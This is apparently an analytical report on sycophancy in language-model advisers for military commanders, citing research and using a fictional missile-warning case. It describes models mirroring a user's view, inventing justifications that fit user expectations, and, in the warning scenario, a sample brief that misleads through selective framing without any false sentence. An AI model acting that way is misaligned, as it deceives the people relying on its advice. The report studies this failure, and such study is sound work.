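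Vennemeyer and colleagues then added a multiple of each direction to the hidden state as the model wrote its answer. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but changed little how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. Adding the direction for praise increased praise and left agreement almost unchanged. They got similar results with two smaller models, and the separation also held in freer conversations over several turns.

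The model evidently had information that distinguished the false claims from the true ones. But it almost never accepted a false claim in this test before the researchers altered its hidden states, so the experiment shows a way to produce sycophantic agreement but does not measure how often it arises without intervention. The direction might also track falsehood in general rather than a tendency to please, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to honesty and deception. The questions were also much easier than the exam questions that Wang and colleagues used. A model may still represent 18 − 12 as 6 internally while it writes 5, yet never form a clear internal answer to a harder question once the user has answered it.

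Distinguishing praise from agreement matters in a military setting because an armed force would probably want an adviser with a dry, formal tone. If developers remove the compliments, the adviser may sound more independent but still accept a commander's wrong figure for the enemy's strength.

Asking the adviser to explain itself also won't settle whether it has merely agreed with the commander. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI decision support for commanders, warns that language models make up justifications for their recommendations. Citing earlier experiments, it adds that these justifications tend to fit what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer. A commander who asks for the adviser's reasoning could therefore get a persuasive case for his own view.

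### Which cues draw agreement

The simplest cue for a model to agree is a user's stated opinion. In tests by Wang and colleagues, "I believe the right answer is B" was enough to produce agreement, without any argument, threat or repeated pressure.

A model's agreement also depends on whose opinion it is given. Wang and colleagues compared a user who described himself as an expert and wrote "I believe" with one who reported that an expert held the same belief, and did the same for beginners and people of intermediate skill. All seven models agreed more when the opinion was the user's own, by 13.6% on average. The researchers' untested suggestion is that models, as people may do, treat "I" as a direct appeal and "they" as a report about someone else. If the effect carries over to military decision aids, a commander who types in his own view would get more agreement than a staff officer who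 passes it on, though the staff officer would still get some.

A user can also ask for confirmation by adding a tag such as "right?" to a statement. Parikh put the 20 personal decisions to 106 models, including many from 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. Each test covered both options, such as the startup and the corporate job, so that a model's preference would cancel out. A "no" could mean disagreement or a refusal to choose, so Parikh measured only how often models answered yes.

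On average, models said yes 7.1 points less often to "The startup is the better choice, right?" than to the neutral question. The change over time was larger: GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes 4 points more often to the tagged question, while GPT-6.1 Sol said yes 28 points less often. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Haiku said yes 7 points more often and Claude Sonnet 5.5 said yes 39 points less often. The older models' small increases are weak evidence on their own, but release order predicted the trend within model families. The trend depended on which question the tagged version was compared with. When Parikh compared it with "Should I go with the startup?", models from every generation said yes less often to the tagged version, and release order did not predict the difference.

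Telling the model that the user had settled on an option raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less than its baseline when it saw the tag and 48 points more when the user announced a decision. If recent models had grown wary of users who seek agreement, Luna should have agreed less in both cases, since both show what the user wants to hear. Parikh concludes that models respond to the form of the request, perhaps because developers trained them on similar questions, though the study cannot identify the cause.

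Some of the 24 points may be legitimate deference. If a user has settled on a name for his cat, his liking it is a good reason to call it the better choice. Choosing a job is partly a matter of taste too, and a one-word answer doesn't show whether the model changed its assessment of the facts or accepted the user's priorities. The number of soldiers holding a riverbank doesn't depend on the user's preferences, so they would be no reason to agree with his claim about it. The tests by Wang and colleagues are closer to the riverbank case because their questions have right answers, but the models tested were older and much smaller.

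The trend does not settle whether sycophancy is just a lack of competence that will disappear as models improve. Newer models, which are generally more capable, resist tags more but still give way to the same preference when it is expressed in another form. OpenAI, at least, also trained specifically against sycophancy in the meantime, so the improvement may not be due to greater capability alone. Parikh could not separate the effect of ability from that of release date. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023), which found that sycophancy grew with model size.

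Pressure to agree can also build up during a conversation. Shomik Jain and colleagues found that earlier interaction with a user often increases sycophancy, according to Parikh. A planning session could give an adviser hours of messages in which the commander's view becomes steadily clearer. The adviser may also change an unwelcome estimate after the commander rejects it, which is sycophantic if the rebuttal adds no new evidence. Researchers have built tests for this that use increasingly forceful rebuttals.

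### Expertise, conviction and rank

The evidence on whether language models defer to a user's expertise, confidence and rank is different for each cue. A junior officer may find it harder to contradict an experienced, confident general than to contradict a hesitant captain, and one might expect a model trained on so much human writing to behave the same way. That example combines all three cues, which need to be considered separately.

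Wang and colleagues tested whether a user's stated expertise affected how often a model agreed with a wrong answer. Users introduced themselves before giving the answer, for example as a novice who had just started exploring statistics or a researcher who regularly contributed to quantum computing. The level of expertise made little difference, changing the rate of agreement within any one model by at most 4.4%.

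The researchers conclude that models do not represent the user's expertise internally, but their evidence does not go that far. They examined only two of the seven models. In Llama, the average hidden states for beginners and advanced users pointed in similar directions (cosine 0.903), but those for intermediate and advanced users were even closer (0.997). Llama may therefore encode some difference between beginners and advanced users without using it. There is stronger evidence that claimed expertise had little effect on the answers.

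These models gave way about equally to professors and to beginners in the same subject. That counts against the defence that sycophantic models merely overrate a user's belief as evidence, because someone who weighed beliefs as evidence would listen more to the professor. The models' behaviour looks more like a response to the mere presence of an opinion. Larger current models may be better at using information about a user's expertise, and if so, greater agreement with an expert would sometimes be reasonable.

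A user's confidence has mixed effects on a model's agreement. In Parikh's study, models agreed more with an unsure user than with a confident one when only the tag differed. "The startup is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than the same sentence with "right?", and 103 of the 106 models agreed more with the "maybe?" version. Some of the gap comes from the meaning of the words, because a model can accept that either option might be better. The gap was still 20.6 points with "I should go with the startup, maybe?", where this is less of a problem. Most of the gap arose because "right?" lowered agreement, while "maybe?" raised it only slightly above the neutral level.

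Post-training seems to produce this gap. None of the four open model series clearly showed it after pretraining, but all four showed a gap of 10 to 28 points by the end of training.

A firm statement makes a model more likely to agree, whereas a confident tag such as "right?" can make a recent model less likely to. Besides the 24-point increase for users who had settled on an option, Parikh cites Dubois and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophancy increased as users moved from asking a question to making a statement and then to expressing conviction. A commander who asks "The far bank is weakly held, right?" might meet some resistance from a recent model. If he writes "I'm convinced the far bank is weakly held. Assess a dawn crossing", he may get more agreement, even though he sounds at least as sure.

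None of these experiments tested rank. A model might respond differently to a general's rank, which mainly gives him authority over other people, than to a professor's title, which suggests knowledge of a subject. The military could also instruct a model to support the commander's intent, which none of the academic tests did. The small effect of expertise is a reason to doubt that rank alone has a large effect, but it doesn't rule that out.

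Rank could still matter indirectly. Commanders make decisions and announce them, so their messages and planning documents probably contain a greater number of firm statements than those of the junior staff who gather information for them. An adviser that ignored rank could then agree with commanders more often because of how they write.

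## How sycophantic error differs from classifier error

When an adviser agrees with a commander, he has to judge how strongly its agreement suggests that he is right. Judging how far to trust a classifier's label is easier, because testers can run the classifier on images whose contents they already know and count its mistakes. An adviser could score just as well on such a test, yet its agreement could still be very weak evidence that the commander is right, because it makes some of its mistakes by copying his.

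### Counting a classifier's mistakes

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). A classifier that looks for missile launchers can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by labeling a truck as a launcher, or miss a launcher by labeling it as a truck.

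Testers record both in a confusion matrix, a table that sets the classifier's labels against the correct ones. In this invented example they use 1,000 images of vehicles, 100 of which show launchers:

| Classifier's label | Image shows a launcher | Image shows another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 | 90 (false alarms) |
| Other vehicle | 10 (misses) | 810 |

The classifier is 90% accurate, since 900 of its labels are correct. Its recall, the share of launchers that it finds, is also 90%. But its precision, the share of its launcher labels that are correct, is only 50%, because other vehicles are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces 90 false alarms. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, suggests that staffs use the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, to check how well a system flags anomalies. This classifier would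 score 0.64 out of 1.

A launcher label appears on 90% of the launcher images and 10% of the others, so it is nine times as likely when the image shows a launcher. This number is the label's likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a launcher before seeing the label by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. In the test, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 1 to 1, which matches the precision of 50%.

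The ratio stays at 9 whatever the analyst hopes to find, because the image is the classifier's only input. Testers can therefore measure the matrix in advance, and it will hold for any analyst who works with similar images.

### What an adviser's agreement is worth

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows what changes when an adviser's input includes the commander's lean. Suppose the commander must decide whether the far bank of a river is weakly held and leans towards yes. The adviser's own assessment is right with probability *a* = 0.9, and its errors are independent of his. With probability *s*, the mirroring rate, it repeats his lean instead of reporting its assessment.

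If his lean is right, the adviser agrees either because it mirrors him or because it assesses the question correctly. If his lean is wrong, it agrees either because it mirrors him or because its own assessment is wrong too. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore

[*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)]

An adviser that never mirrors has a ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, the same as the classifier's. When *s* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7.

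Suppose the commander is 60% sure that the bank is weakly held, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If he takes the adviser's agreement at face value, he multiplies the odds by 9 and becomes 93% sure. But if the adviser mirrors him half the time, he should multiply them by only 1.7 and be 72% sure. Even if it mirrors him only one time in ten, he should multiply them by 4.8 rather than 9.

Making the adviser more competent barely helps. If its own assessment were always right but it still mirrored half the time, the ratio would rise only from 1.7 to 2. The ratio can never exceed 1/*s*, however good the assessment is. Keeping the assessment at 90% and cutting the mirroring rate to one in ten would raise the ratio far more, which is a statistical reason to treat loyalty to the mission separately from competence.

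Mirroring never produces an objection, so every objection reflects the adviser's own assessment and is as informative as one from an honest adviser. It is nine times as likely when the commander is wrong as when he is right, so one objection should take him from 60% sure to 14%. But an adviser that mirrors half the time objects to a wrong lean only 45% of the time, compared with 90% for an honest adviser. The commander should therefore take its objections very seriously and give its agreement little weight.

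The model's figure of 9 for sincere agreement is too high when an adviser and its commander read the same reports, as they often do in practice, because a bad report can mislead both of them.

### Why average accuracy hides the fault

An adviser's accuracy in this model is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*a*, where *s* is the mirroring rate, *c* is how often the commander's lean is right, and *a* is how often the adviser's own assessment is right. If both are right 90% of the time, the mirroring rate does not affect accuracy. The table covers the range from complete honesty to complete mirroring.

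| Mirroring rate | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Warranted confidence after agreement, from 60% | Accuracy if the commander is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if he is right 50% of the time | Both wrong, if he is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 93% | 90% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 88% | 90% | 86% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 79% | 90% | 78% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 72% | 90% | 70% | 5.5% |
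| 1 | 1.0 | 60% | 90% | 50% | 10.0% |

Suppose the commander who is right 90% of the time asks 1,000 questions. An honest adviser gets 100 of them wrong. The commander is right in 90 of those cases, so he hears a mistaken objection and can go back to the reports. Both are wrong in only ten. The adviser that mirrors him half the time also gets 100 wrong, but both are wrong in 55 of those cases, and the commander hears no objection that would make him check his answer.

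With a commander who is right 95% of the time, the same mirroring would raise the adviser's accuracy from 90% to 92.5%. A procurement office that compared the two products on questions from its best officers would buy the sycophantic one. The fault lowers average accuracy only when the people asking are often wrong. With a commander who is right 50% of the time, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%.

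Leaving users' opinions out of the test doesn't solve the problem, because the test then measures only the adviser's own assessment. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models trained to be warmer with the originals. The warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions, and 11 points more when the user added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. A test using only plain questions would have shown that the warm models were less reliable, but it would have understated the difference.

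Counting only the right answers that a model abandons also misses some sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with medical and mathematical questions, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Some of the other changes may have replaced a wrong answer with a right one, which would improve a model's score even if the user's disagreement was the only reason for the change.

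*BASIL* (2025) points out that counting every change as sycophancy would overcount it, because some changes are reasonable updates. It also notes that measuring accuracy requires known right answers, which makes accuracy less useful for subjective or uncertain questions.

### Why a vote among advisers fails

A common safeguard against error is to ask several advisers and take the majority answer. This works well if each adviser is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. When the commander's lean is wrong, each of three honest advisers from the model makes the same mistake 10% of the time, but at least two of them make it only 2.8% of the time.

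Suppose instead that each of the three advisers independently mirrors him half the time. Each endorses his wrong lean 55% of the time, and the majority endorses it about 57% of the time, so the vote does slightly worse than a single adviser. Five advisers would do worse still, at 59%. Voting does worse than a single adviser at any mirroring rate above 0.44, because each adviser is then more likely to be wrong than right. Mirroring him at different moments gives little protection because every instance adds a vote for the same wrong answer.

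This would again not show up in average accuracy. If a commander is right 90% of the time, replacing one mirroring adviser with a vote of three raises accuracy from 90% to almost 94%. The vote removes nearly all mistaken objections to his good ideas but slightly increases endorsements of his bad ones.

A stricter voting rule looks more promising. If the commander acts only when all three advisers agree, they approve a wrong lean 17% of the time, but they also hold him back 14% of the time when he is right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often he is wrong and how much worse a failed crossing is than a missed chance. The rule works this well only if the advisers mirror him independently. If the same wording makes all three mirror him together half the time, they unanimously approve a wrong lean about 50% of the time.

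Models probably would not mirror a user's views independently of one another, since even their ordinary mistakes are correlated. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. To measure shared error, they assumed a hidden score behind each vote and estimated the correlation between two voters' scores, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When they asked the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking again gave almost no new information. It was about 0.6 between openly released models from different developers' families.

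Shared error limits how much a vote can achieve even when it has a very large number of voters. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the error rate of the majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 90% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 5%. Independent voters would approach zero. Li and Hai also found that majority rule was often the wrong rule. Choosing the required number of votes according to the cost of each kind of mistake, and allowing for shared error, reduced the committees' losses by about 16%.

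Other studies also found that models often make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so a panel of better models may not be more independent.

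The same problem affects numerical estimates, which are closer to a count of enemy soldiers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. If errors have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* estimates are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, so thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

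These studies measured mistakes that models share because of what they have learned or failed to learn. None set out to test how a user's preference affects the models' answers. If a commander shows every model on a panel which option he favors, he adds another source of shared error.

### Plans and forecasts without an answer key

A confusion matrix requires right answers, which nobody has for much of an adviser's work. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the Army War College, bases his criticism of current testing on this difficulty. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a commentary based on the monograph, he accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers. An operator can, at least in principle, check whether a vehicle is a launcher, and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong. Pfaff thinks the standard works much less well for plans, predictions and assessments of enemy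 intent. People cannot check these in advance, and even the outcome may not settle whether they were right, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, may have no answer that anyone can confirm. His example is Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat, against the accepted principles of the time. Vicksburg fell, but Pfaff allows that the decision may have been a gamble under political pressure rather than a brilliant judgment. Neither Grant nor his subordinate William Sherman had any independent way to measure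 the plan's chances of success beforehand.

The distinction is sound, but Pfaff's dividing line needs some adjustment. He puts summaries among the tasks for which reliability works reasonably well, but a summary misled the officer with the four reports. Forecasts can be checked to some extent. One river crossing can't show whether a one-in-three risk of failure was the right estimate, but if an adviser gives that estimate for 300 crossings, about 100 should fail if the estimate is right. In practice, armed forces rarely have 300 comparable crossings.

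When testers have no answer key, they can also detect mirroring more easily than they can measure accuracy. They don't need to know the true figure to compare the answers an adviser gives to users who hope for different results.

Pfaff proposes to judge such systems by how well the people and machines together fit their environment. Some of his measures could expose a sycophantic answer. For example, staff officers would list competing hypotheses and score the extent to which each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. An adviser that endorsed the commander's hypothesis when most of the reports contradicted it would do badly on this measure.

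Another of Pfaff's measures, cognitive resonance, would reward mirroring. He adopts it from the researchers Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, who define it as the degree, on a scale from 0 to 1, to which a system's recommendations correspond to "the evolving preferences and expectations of the decision-maker". In the mirroring model, an adviser that always repeats the commander's lean would get a perfect score while telling him nothing. If the commander is right 90% of the time, an honest adviser agrees with him in 82% of cases and one that mirrors half the time agrees in 91%, so the sycophantic adviser would score higher. Pfaff does warn that relying on a match with human experience can reinforce biases, and he wants soldiers to question what the machine produces. But an armed force that adopted the measure as Putnoki and Orosz define it would be selecting for sycophancy.

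Expert judges are another substitute for an answer key. Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) describes a project, reported in "Can AI Pass the US Army War College?", in which three faculty panels tested language models. Experienced officers can recognise a badly argued plan, but they can also prefer a plan because it suits their own views, as raters do in preference training. A panel's approval is therefore weak evidence that a model would contradict its members.

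### Where the contrast is weaker

Classifier errors are not random either. Pfaff notes that AI systems can fail as conditions move away from those in their training data. If all ten missed launchers in the invented test were under a new kind of camouflage net, the classifier's 90% recall would be no help to a unit whose enemy had just started using those nets. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. A field of inflatable launchers might produce dozens of false alarms in an afternoon. It might also fool the commander, but the classifier would then match his mistakes only because the same decoys deceived both, and its labels would stay the same if he changed his mind.

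An operator's expectations can also affect a classifier's labels through its threshold. Many classifiers score each image and apply the launcher label only if the score passes this threshold. A unit that expects launchers, or fears missing one, may reasonably lower it. In the invented test, this might raise the number of launchers found from 90 to 98 and the number of false alarms from 90 to 300, which would reduce the likelihood ratio of a launcher label from 9 to about 3. But the threshold is a visible setting that applies to every image, and testers can draw up a new matrix for it. With an adviser, the user can reveal a new leaning in any message, and no display shows how much it has affected the answer.

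The mirroring model is also too simple because it gives the adviser one rate for every question. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They first asked each question many times to see how much a model's answers varied. Then, after the model had chosen an answer, they suggested a different, wrong one and counted how often it switched. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time if it had originally given the same answer every time, and 21.9% if its answers had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. But Olmo 3.1 32B hardly switched on business questions in either case.

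Guo and colleagues reserve the term "pure sycophancy" for switching by a model that had been consistent. They attribute the rest partly to uncertainty, much as an unsure person may defer to someone who seems to know. This explanation is fair, and it suggests that better knowledge would remove some of the switching. But in their basic test, the suggestion came with no argument or evidence, so an uncertain model had little reason to adopt it.

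Models also generally switched more often when Guo and colleagues attributed the new answer to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Wang and colleagues had found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Their users claimed expertise before the model answered, whereas Guo and colleagues cited an outside expert to challenge the model's answer. Guo and colleagues also tested larger and newer models. Either difference might explain the conflict.

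Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably help when it is uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, all three were less likely to change a correct answer to an uncertain one when the user stated a false belief. But initially uncertain answers became more likely to change to the user's wrong answer, which happened 56.1% of the time for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao.

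The rates that Guo and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 can only roughly illustrate what this variation could mean for a commander, because they measure how often the model gave way to a challenge, not how often it mirrored a user's lean in its first answer. If the adviser's own assessment were still right 90% of the time, a mirroring rate of 5.5% would give its agreement a likelihood ratio of about 6, and 21.9% would give a ratio of about 3. An uncertain adviser is also likely to be wrong more often. If its own assessment were right only 70% of the time when it was uncertain, the higher mirroring rate would give a ratio of 1.7, about the same as for a 90%-accurate adviser that mirrors half the time. Its agreement would then be least informative on hard questions, where a commander most needs a second opinion.

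## What the failure would look like in a crisis

A commander learns least from an adviser's agreement when the question is hard, and few questions are harder than whether an ambiguous warning means that an attack has begun. There seems to be no publicly documented case in which sycophantic advice from an AI system caused a military error. The PLA Daily article that Liu describes names no incident. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) calls sycophancy an emerging risk for targeting and planning tools and theorises about its effects.

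The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Armed forces rarely publish what an officer typed and what a model replied. Even with those records, investigators would have to rerun the exchange without the officer's opinion to see whether it had changed the reply. An invented case can show what they would look for.

### A warning at 03:10

In this fictional case, a satellite that watches for the heat of rocket engines detects three bright spots at a rival state's missile base at 03:10. If they are missiles, they will land at about 03:35. The general on duty at the national warning centre must tell the head of government by 03:20 whether the country is under attack. At 03:16 he turns to a language-model adviser, which has seven reports:

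- The satellite detected three heat sources, and its software rates the match with a missile launch as "high".
- A ground radar that covers the likely route has detected nothing. It is working, and by 03:15 it should have detected any missiles launched at 03:10.
- The satellite has mistaken fires for launches twice this year, and a grass fire has been burning near the base since the afternoon.
- The rival raised the alert level of its missile forces two days ago.
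- It did the same at the start of its annual exercise in each of the last three years, and this year's exercise began two days ago.
- Radio traffic at the base is heavier than usual.
- The rival's foreign minister threatened "grave consequences" yesterday in a border dispute.

Together these reports point to a false alarm. The radar report is the strongest evidence, because the radar should be able to detect three missiles in flight. The fire could explain the heat, and the exercise could explain the alert and the radio traffic. Radars can fail, so an attack is still possible, and an adviser might reasonably put the chance at one in twenty.

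But the general has followed the border dispute for weeks and expects an attack. He writes, "I'm convinced this is an attack. Summarise the evidence for my call."

### Where the lean can enter

The general's lean can affect the adviser's output at six points. None of the sycophantic outputs below contains a false statement.

| Point of entry | Candid output | Sycophantic output |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "Four reports are consistent with an attack. Three count against it." | "Four reports are consistent with an attack." |
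| Choice of reports | Puts the satellite and the radar first | Puts the satellite, the alert, the radio traffic and the threat first |
| Contrary evidence | "The radar is working and has detected nothing, though it should have seen missiles by 03:15." | "The radar has not yet confirmed a launch." |
| Stated confidence | "The chance of an attack is about one in twenty." | "The satellite software rates the match with a launch as high." |
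| Options offered | "You could report an unconfirmed warning, move leaders to shelter and check the radar again at 03:18." | "Bombers can take off within eight minutes of an order." |
| Reply when the general objects that radar is always late | "If you know of such delays at this radar, the estimate should change. The reports mention none." | "Radar can be late, and its silence does not rule out an attack." |

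The general's request is ambiguous. "The evidence for my call" could mean all the relevant evidence or only the evidence that supports his view. An adviser that takes the narrow meaning can seem obedient, but its answer doesn't help the general tell the head of government whether an attack is happening.

Any summary of seven reports must leave something out, so the order in which an adviser presents them is better evidence of deference than an omission alone. An empty radar screen is a much better indication of whether missiles are in the air than heavy radio traffic is, so an adviser that puts the radio traffic first must have some reason other than its value as evidence.

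The phrase "not yet confirmed" presents evidence against an attack as a delay in confirming one. The sycophantic confidence statement is also misleading. The software's rating measures how closely three spots of heat resemble launches, but the general will probably hear it as the adviser's confidence that the country is under attack.

The options would be legitimate if he had asked how to retaliate, but he has not. A list that starts with bombers presupposes that the attack is real, and it leaves out the steps he could easily reverse if the alarm proved false.

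His objection about the radar is the hardest to handle well, because he may have seen this radar send its reports late. The candid reply is to ask him what he has seen, while the sycophantic reply is to give way to a general remark about radars.

### A misleading brief with no false sentence

Assembled into one message, the sycophantic outputs might read:

> At 03:10 the satellite detected three heat sources at the missile base, and its software rates them a close match for a launch. The rival raised the alert level of its missile forces two days ago, and its foreign minister threatened grave consequences yesterday. Radio traffic at the base is heavier than usual. The radar has not yet confirmed a launch. Bombers can take off within eight minutes of an order.

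A candid brief of about the same length might read:

> This is probably a false alarm, with about a one-in-twenty chance of an attack. The satellite detected three heat sources at the base, but a working radar that should have detected missiles by 03:15 has detected none. Fires have triggered false launch warnings from this satellite twice this year, and one is burning near the base now. The raised alert matches the start of the annual exercise. I recommend checking the radar again at 03:18 before you call.

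A deputy who checked the first brief against the reports, sentence by sentence, would find no error. She would have more trouble checking the second, because its figure of one in twenty appears in none of the reports. This kind of fact-checking could therefore make the sycophantic brief look more reliable.

In *Sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a paper that draws the same contrast between hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, and sycophancy, which is "a bias in the selection of the data people see". To catch this bias, the deputy would have to read all seven reports, which would take the time the summary was supposed to save.

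### A commander who expects a false alarm

Suppose instead that at 03:15 the radar picks up two objects climbing from the base toward the country, and the other six reports stay the same. A grass fire can't produce radar tracks, so an attack is now much more likely. But this general was on duty for both of the satellite's earlier mistakes. He writes: "It's that satellite again. Confirm, so I can stand everyone down."

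A sycophantic adviser could reply that the satellite has mistaken fires for launches twice this year, that a fire is burning near the base, and that the rival raises its alert level at the start of every annual exercise. It could add that the radar shows two tracks "which analysts have not yet identified". Again, every statement is true. If the general stands his people down, the head of government loses the minutes in which leaders could have reached shelter and bombers could have taken off.

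Sycophancy is therefore different from a tendency to escalate. Training the adviser to be more cautious about reporting attacks might help the first general but would make things worse for the second. A test that pooled both cases could show no bias toward alarm or calm, because the two errors would cancel out.

### Two sensors and one summary

Nuclear warning centres look for confirmation from sensors that work in different ways. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the rocket. American officers call the use of both "dual phenomenology". Sunlight or a fire can fool the heat sensor but not the radar, and a software fault in the radar doesn't affect the satellite. Because the two sensors have different causes of error, they should seldom be wrong at the same time.

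Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of falsely reporting a launch on any given night. If their errors are independent, both will do so on one night in 10,000. Now suppose that one adviser summarises both streams for a general who suspects an attack as soon as he hears of the satellite's alarm. Let *f* be the radar's false-alarm rate and *s* the adviser's mirroring rate, here the probability that it presents the radar data as supporting him whatever they contain. After a false satellite alarm, the chance that he also hears of a false confirmation from the radar is

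*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

With *s* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.01, this comes to 30.7% instead of 1%. On about one night in 326, the general would receive a false warning that seemed to come from both sensors. Even at a mirroring rate of 0.05, such warnings would be about six times as common as with independent reports. Cutting the radar's false-alarm rate to a tenth would lower the chance of a false confirmation only from 30.7% to 30.1%.

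These numbers are invented, and a mirroring rate of 0.3 is implausibly high when the radar screen is empty, since the adviser would have to make up a track. Mirroring is more likely when the radar shows a faint trace that could be a missile or a flock of birds. "A possible track" and "probable clutter" might both be fair descriptions, and the adviser could give the general whichever one fits the way the general already leans.

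Even an adviser with no tendency to please could weaken the second check. If its inputs include the satellite alarm, it may rate a faint radar trace as more likely to be a missile. That is sound for a single overall estimate, but if the general then treats the "possible track" as separate confirmation, he counts the satellite alarm twice.

The radar can still serve as an independent check on the satellite alarm if somebody reads it without knowing about the alarm or the general's opinion, and the general hears that reading directly. Giving each sensor its own adviser would not be enough if both advisers could see the general's messages.

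### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and collected accurate data. The crew's reports to Captain Rogers did not match that data.

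Soon after the airliner took off, an operator detected the kind of identification signal that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal, which may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, though Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. At least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly, according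 to the newspaper's *Tragedy Without Blame*.

The case shows that a commander with accurate sensors can still be misled if he learns what they detect through someone else's interpretation. The support of three more people may also have added little if they had all heard the first report. In both respects, Rogers was in the same position as the general who relies on a summary.

The case doesn't show that the crew told Rogers what he wanted to hear. They had labelled the contact an F-14, so his view of it depended partly on their reports, and they were working during a gun battle. Crowe also doubted that the mistaken report of a descent was decisive. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military shared, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe was defending an American commander and put most of the blame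 on Iran, so his view that the errors mattered little deserves some caution.

Software might have done better at the step that failed, because it can easily compare two altitudes. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would mark a contact as "ascending" or "descending". A language-model adviser could have made the same comparison. But if it had also received the crew's messages about an attacking F-14, they could have biased it toward the wrong answer, which could not happen with a simple altitude display.

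### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's control centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm. In interviews after the Cold War, Petrov said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

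The satellites' mistake was a classifier error that would have occurred whoever was on duty. Petrov's account shows the value of a second kind of sensor and of an officer willing to report doubt when the equipment indicates an attack. Petrov reported his doubt less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very tense.

The Petrov incident is of limited use as a warning about sycophancy. Petrov suspected a false alarm, so an adviser that agreed with him would have been right. The same adviser would have encouraged an officer who expected an attack. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed, because a real attack with five missiles would have looked just as unlikely to him. The story rests largely on his own recollections, and it is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

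### Language models in crisis simulations

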